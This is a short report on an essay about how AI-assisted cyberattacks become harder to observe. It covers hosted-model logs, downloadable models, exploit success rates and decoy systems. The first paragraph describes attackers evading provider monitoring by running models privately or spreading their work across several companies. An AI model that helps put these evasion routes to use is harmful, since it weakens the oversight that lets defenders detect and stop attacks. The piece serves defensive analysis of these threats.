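Logs kept by companies that host models give the clearest view of how attackers use AI, because they show exactly what users asked the models to do. Anthropic used its logs to uncover the first large state-backed attack campaign that relied on AI. But attackers who download a model and run it privately leave no such logs, and those who use hosted models can split their work among several companies so that each sees only part of it.

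According to the essay, attackers will leave hosted models if downloadable ones become about as cost-effective, if safeguards become too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best models. The first condition may be nearly met. Lbath and colleagues report that in Anthropic's comparison on browser-engine flaws, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. Across twelve security benchmarks, they estimate that downloadable models trail closed ones by about eight months. Attackers may still pay for hosted models when that lead matters.

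More AI attacks will produce more evidence, even if each attack is harder to recognise. According to the essay, visibility will therefore fall most for the most sophisticated attacks. Victims already keep most attacks private, and the US Justice Department found that only 15% of cybercrime reaches law enforcement.

The exploitation catalogues should lose less of their value than the logs, because a decoy computer can record an exploit no matter which model wrote it or where that model ran. Researchers could still learn which flaws attackers use, but would find it harder to tell whether the attackers used AI. The essay suggests building decoys that draw out information about the AI agents attacking them.
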